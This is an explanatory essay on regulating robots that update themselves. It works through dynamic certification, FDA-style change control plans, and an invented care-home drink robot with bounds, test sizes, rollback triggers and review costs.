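Bakirtzis and colleagues distinguish design decisions from deployment decisions. Design decisions determine how the system works, including what it is designed to maximise. Deployment decisions determine where and for what people may use it. Certifiers often examine only deployment decisions. For the hospital robot, that would mean asking whether it may use corridor A without asking whether the penalty for a near-collision should be 600 seconds or 200. Dynamic certification covers both kinds of decision and starts before the robot is built, when changes are cheapest.

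Engineers record these decisions in formal models, which they keep updating as "living documents". In the paper's example, a drone and a delivery robot work in the same area. If the drone loses its radio connection, it has to land where it is, possibly on the robot. The requirement is

$$\neg\,\text{crash}\ \ \mathcal{U}\ \ \text{goal},$$

which means that no crash happens before the drone reaches its goal. The chance of losing the connection is a parameter $p$, which engineers can leave open until they have data.

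A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why this is useful. Suppose the drone crosses 20 blocks, ends its trip if it loses the connection, and has a 1 in 25 chance of finding the robot in the block where it lands. The chance of a crash is then

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{20}}{25}.$$

| Context | Chance of losing the connection per block | Chance of a crash per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Suburb | 0.1% | 0.08% |
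| City | 2% | 1.3% |

If the assessor accepts at most 0.5%, the drone may fly in the suburb but not in the city. Under the model, any district where $p$ is below about 0.67% would qualify, so evidence that $p$ is that low in the city would change the decision. The designer could instead make the drone land on roofs, which the robot can't reach.

Testing has three stages. Early-phase testing takes place in simulation or the laboratory. In transitional testing, engineers put the system in difficult situations in a controlled real-world setting to find out where it fails. In confirmatory testing, people use it under supervision in the permitted contexts, partly to check whether the system's measure of success differs from theirs. A system can return to an earlier stage at any time.

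Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues extend the proposal beyond engineering in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024). They want the people a robot affects to help set its requirements, which may differ between places even under the same law. They also say explicitly that overseers could restrict or revoke a permission if performance declined or new risks appeared. A drone might start by flying in the countryside by day, gain permission to fly over towns, and later lose that permission. They describe the process for a city delivery robot but haven't carried it out, and they say it needs substantial advances in simulation and modelling.

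### A care robot that learns when to interrupt

Consider an invented robot that offers drinks to 20 residents of a care home. Its maker sells it to prevent dehydration, and this example assumes that the FDA treats it as a medical device. When a drink is due, the robot can speak at once or wait for a better moment. A small network estimates the chance $q$ that an interruption would be unwelcome, based on who the resident is, what they are doing, the temperature and the time since their last drink. The robot speaks once

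$$m \ge 60q,$$

where $m$ is the number of minutes since the drink was due. The maker has decided that an unwelcome interruption is as bad as an hour's delay. If $q$ is 0.2, the robot waits 12 minutes. If a resident keeps objecting during a television programme and $q$ rises to 0.4, it waits 24.

A change control plan for this robot could look like this.

| Element | Sample plan |
|---|---|
| What may change | The network that estimates $q$, separately in each home, by an automatic update once a week |
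| What may not change | The value of 60, the rules for calling a nurse, the detection of people, and the limits on speed and force |
| Bounds | $q$ stays between 0.05 and 0.5, so the robot waits between 3 and 30 minutes; no estimate changes by more than 0.1 a week |
| Safety test | 600 cases in which a resident needs a drink soon; the robot must speak within 10 minutes in all of them |
| Usefulness test | 200 cases in which waiting is better; the robot must interrupt in no more of them than the original or the latest version did |
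| Release | Only if the version passes both tests; staff receive a list of residents whose waiting times have changed |
| Return to the authorised version | A nurse reports a harmful delay; a resident drinks 20% less over three days than in the first month; or more than a fifth of a week's drinks reach the 30-minute limit |
| Stop learning in all homes | Two robots return to the authorised version for the same reason within a month |

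The maker can't predict every estimate the network will produce, but the bounds prevent any estimate from making the robot wait longer than half an hour. The maker can guarantee this limit more easily than it can guarantee good judgement.

The safety test has 600 cases because the robot takes it so often. A version that would fail in 1% of such cases has about a 5% chance of passing a test with 300. If the robot produced a version that bad every week, and the maker used new cases each time, the chance of at least one passing within a year would be 93% with 300 cases and 12% with 600. In a fleet of 200 such robots, about 25 bad versions would still pass the 600-case test in a year, so the maker also needs the bounds and the triggers. Reusing the same cases would be cheaper, but developers might gradually fit the robot to them, and the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

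Under dynamic certification, the same robot would also earn its permissions gradually.

| Stage | Use and context | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Early-phase | Simulated residents | The robot passes both tests in the plan |
| Transitional | A mock lounge, where actors doze, ignore the robot or seem confused | Engineers have fixed the failures they found and stopped finding new ones |
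| Confirmatory | The lounge by day, with staff present | 1,000 drinks without a harmful delay |
| Wider permission | Residents' own rooms by day | Another 1,000 drinks there |

If the robot serves 1,000 drinks without a harmful delay, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that such delays affect fewer than 0.3% of drinks. At 120 drinks a day, serving that many takes just over eight days, but the robot updates itself every seven. The maker would have to pause learning during the count or argue that the bounds make the versions similar enough to count together. Confirmatory testing could also show that residents find the robot a nuisance because 60 is too low. Changing that number is a design decision, so it would need a new review.

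### Returning to an earlier version

The FDA asks whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, but only "if applicable". The maker of a robot that updates itself should treat this as essential, and also has to decide which version to restore.

When a robot learns a mistake, last week's version may already contain it. By the end of its forty quiet nights, the hospital robot had preferred corridor A for about a month, so restoring the version from a week earlier would not have removed that preference. Restoring the version the assessor approved is safer, even though it also discards useful learning.

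Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, note that the rules don't specify which measurements and thresholds should trigger an update or a return to an earlier version. Their software gives each new version a verdict of approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. It separately raises an alarm if the version in use seems to be at risk. They tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The original model detected 72.3% of cases, and one retrained version detected 70.2%. The software sent the retrained version for clinical review because its detection rate, though above the fixed minimum of 66%, was more than 1.5 percentage points below the original's.

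In another test, the researchers corrupted the data so badly that the new version detected only 42.8% of cases. The software rejected it and also raised an alarm about the version in use, which left no version that anyone should rely on. The researchers staged this failure to check the software's logic, and they describe their thresholds as illustrative. But a real robot could also be left without a reliable version if its surroundings had changed since approval. The care home therefore needs a third option that doesn't depend on any learned model, such as a fixed timetable or staff who bring the drinks.

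Their method for detecting changed conditions would be harder to use in a care home. On data from two hospitals, it caught every change of hospital once it had batches of at least 500 patients, but the robot works with only 20 residents. The method detects changes in the data a model receives, but not in what the data mean. If a resident who always dozes after lunch starts dozing because of an illness, the camera images may look the same.

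### Changes that nobody foresaw

A plan covers changes that the maker can describe in advance, but the best reason to let a robot learn is that its maker can't foresee everything. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, make this objection to a European Commission proposal to introduce such plans for medical devices in the EU. They welcome the plans, because the cost of a new assessment often leads manufacturers to freeze their models. But they argue that the plans don't accommodate open-ended adaptation, and that in practice their flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. (The EU's AI Act already exempts changes planned at the first assessment from counting as substantial modifications.)

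A plan can limit the effects of learning without listing the causes, so the objection is only partly right. Suppose a resident's daughter starts phoning every day at three o'clock. The plan doesn't mention these calls, but the robot can learn to wait at that time, and the wait stays within the approved range.

This stops working when the right response is outside the plan. Suppose another resident is losing her hearing. She doesn't answer the robot, which takes her silence to mean the interruption was unwelcome and waits longer each week. It should speak louder or tell a nurse, but the plan lets it learn only how long to wait. The 30-minute limit reduces the harm, and the robot should eventually return to its authorised version because she is drinking less.

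The maker could use such a case as evidence for a new plan. Engineers would find the pattern in the records, add "speak louder if the resident doesn't respond" to the plan and apply to the FDA, which says it would focus its review on what had changed. Staff would have to help the resident in the meantime. Dynamic certification is a similar process in which repeated review is normal. Someone would still have to judge the new behaviour before the robot used it widely.

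The European proposal also includes regulatory sandboxes, in which manufacturers and authorities can test adaptive systems together under agreed conditions. Freyer and colleagues consider these useful but limited, because they are temporary and can't be used to authorise products on a large scale.

The objection matters more for some robots than for others. Most of what the care robot needs to learn affects only the timing of its speech, so a plan can allow nearly all of it. A robot that learns new tasks from a customer's videos would gain much less from a plan, since it fits one as poorly as it fits the EU's rule on a defined task.

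### Who would run and pay for repeated review

Under a change control plan, the manufacturer runs the tests and keeps the records. The FDA reviews the plan at the start and doesn't intend to re-review changes made according to the plan when the manufacturer later applies for something else. This requires little public money, but it relies on the manufacturer to report its own failures honestly.

Dynamic certification needs more outside judgement. Bakirtzis and colleagues assume that regulators or other independent experts can recognise good behaviour and enforce it, but acknowledge that existing standards may be too imprecise for this. It would also need enough experts. If 200 care robots were each updated weekly and each update took two hours to review, the work would take 400 hours a week, or ten full-time reviewers. Checking one update in twenty would take 20 hours a week. It would make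 sense for software to test every version, and for people to examine a sample of versions, every return to an earlier version and every request for wider permission.

The maker should probably pay for the review, since it profits from the updates. But a reviewer whom the maker chooses and can replace has a reason to be lenient, so it would be better for the regulator to collect a fee and assign the reviewer. The care home would contribute its staff's time. Recording 120 drinks a day at one minute each would take nurses two hours, so the robot would have to keep the routine records while nurses report problems.

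These costs are higher per robot for small fleets. A company with ten robots needs the same 600 test cases as a company with 200, so it might reasonably decide to freeze the model instead.
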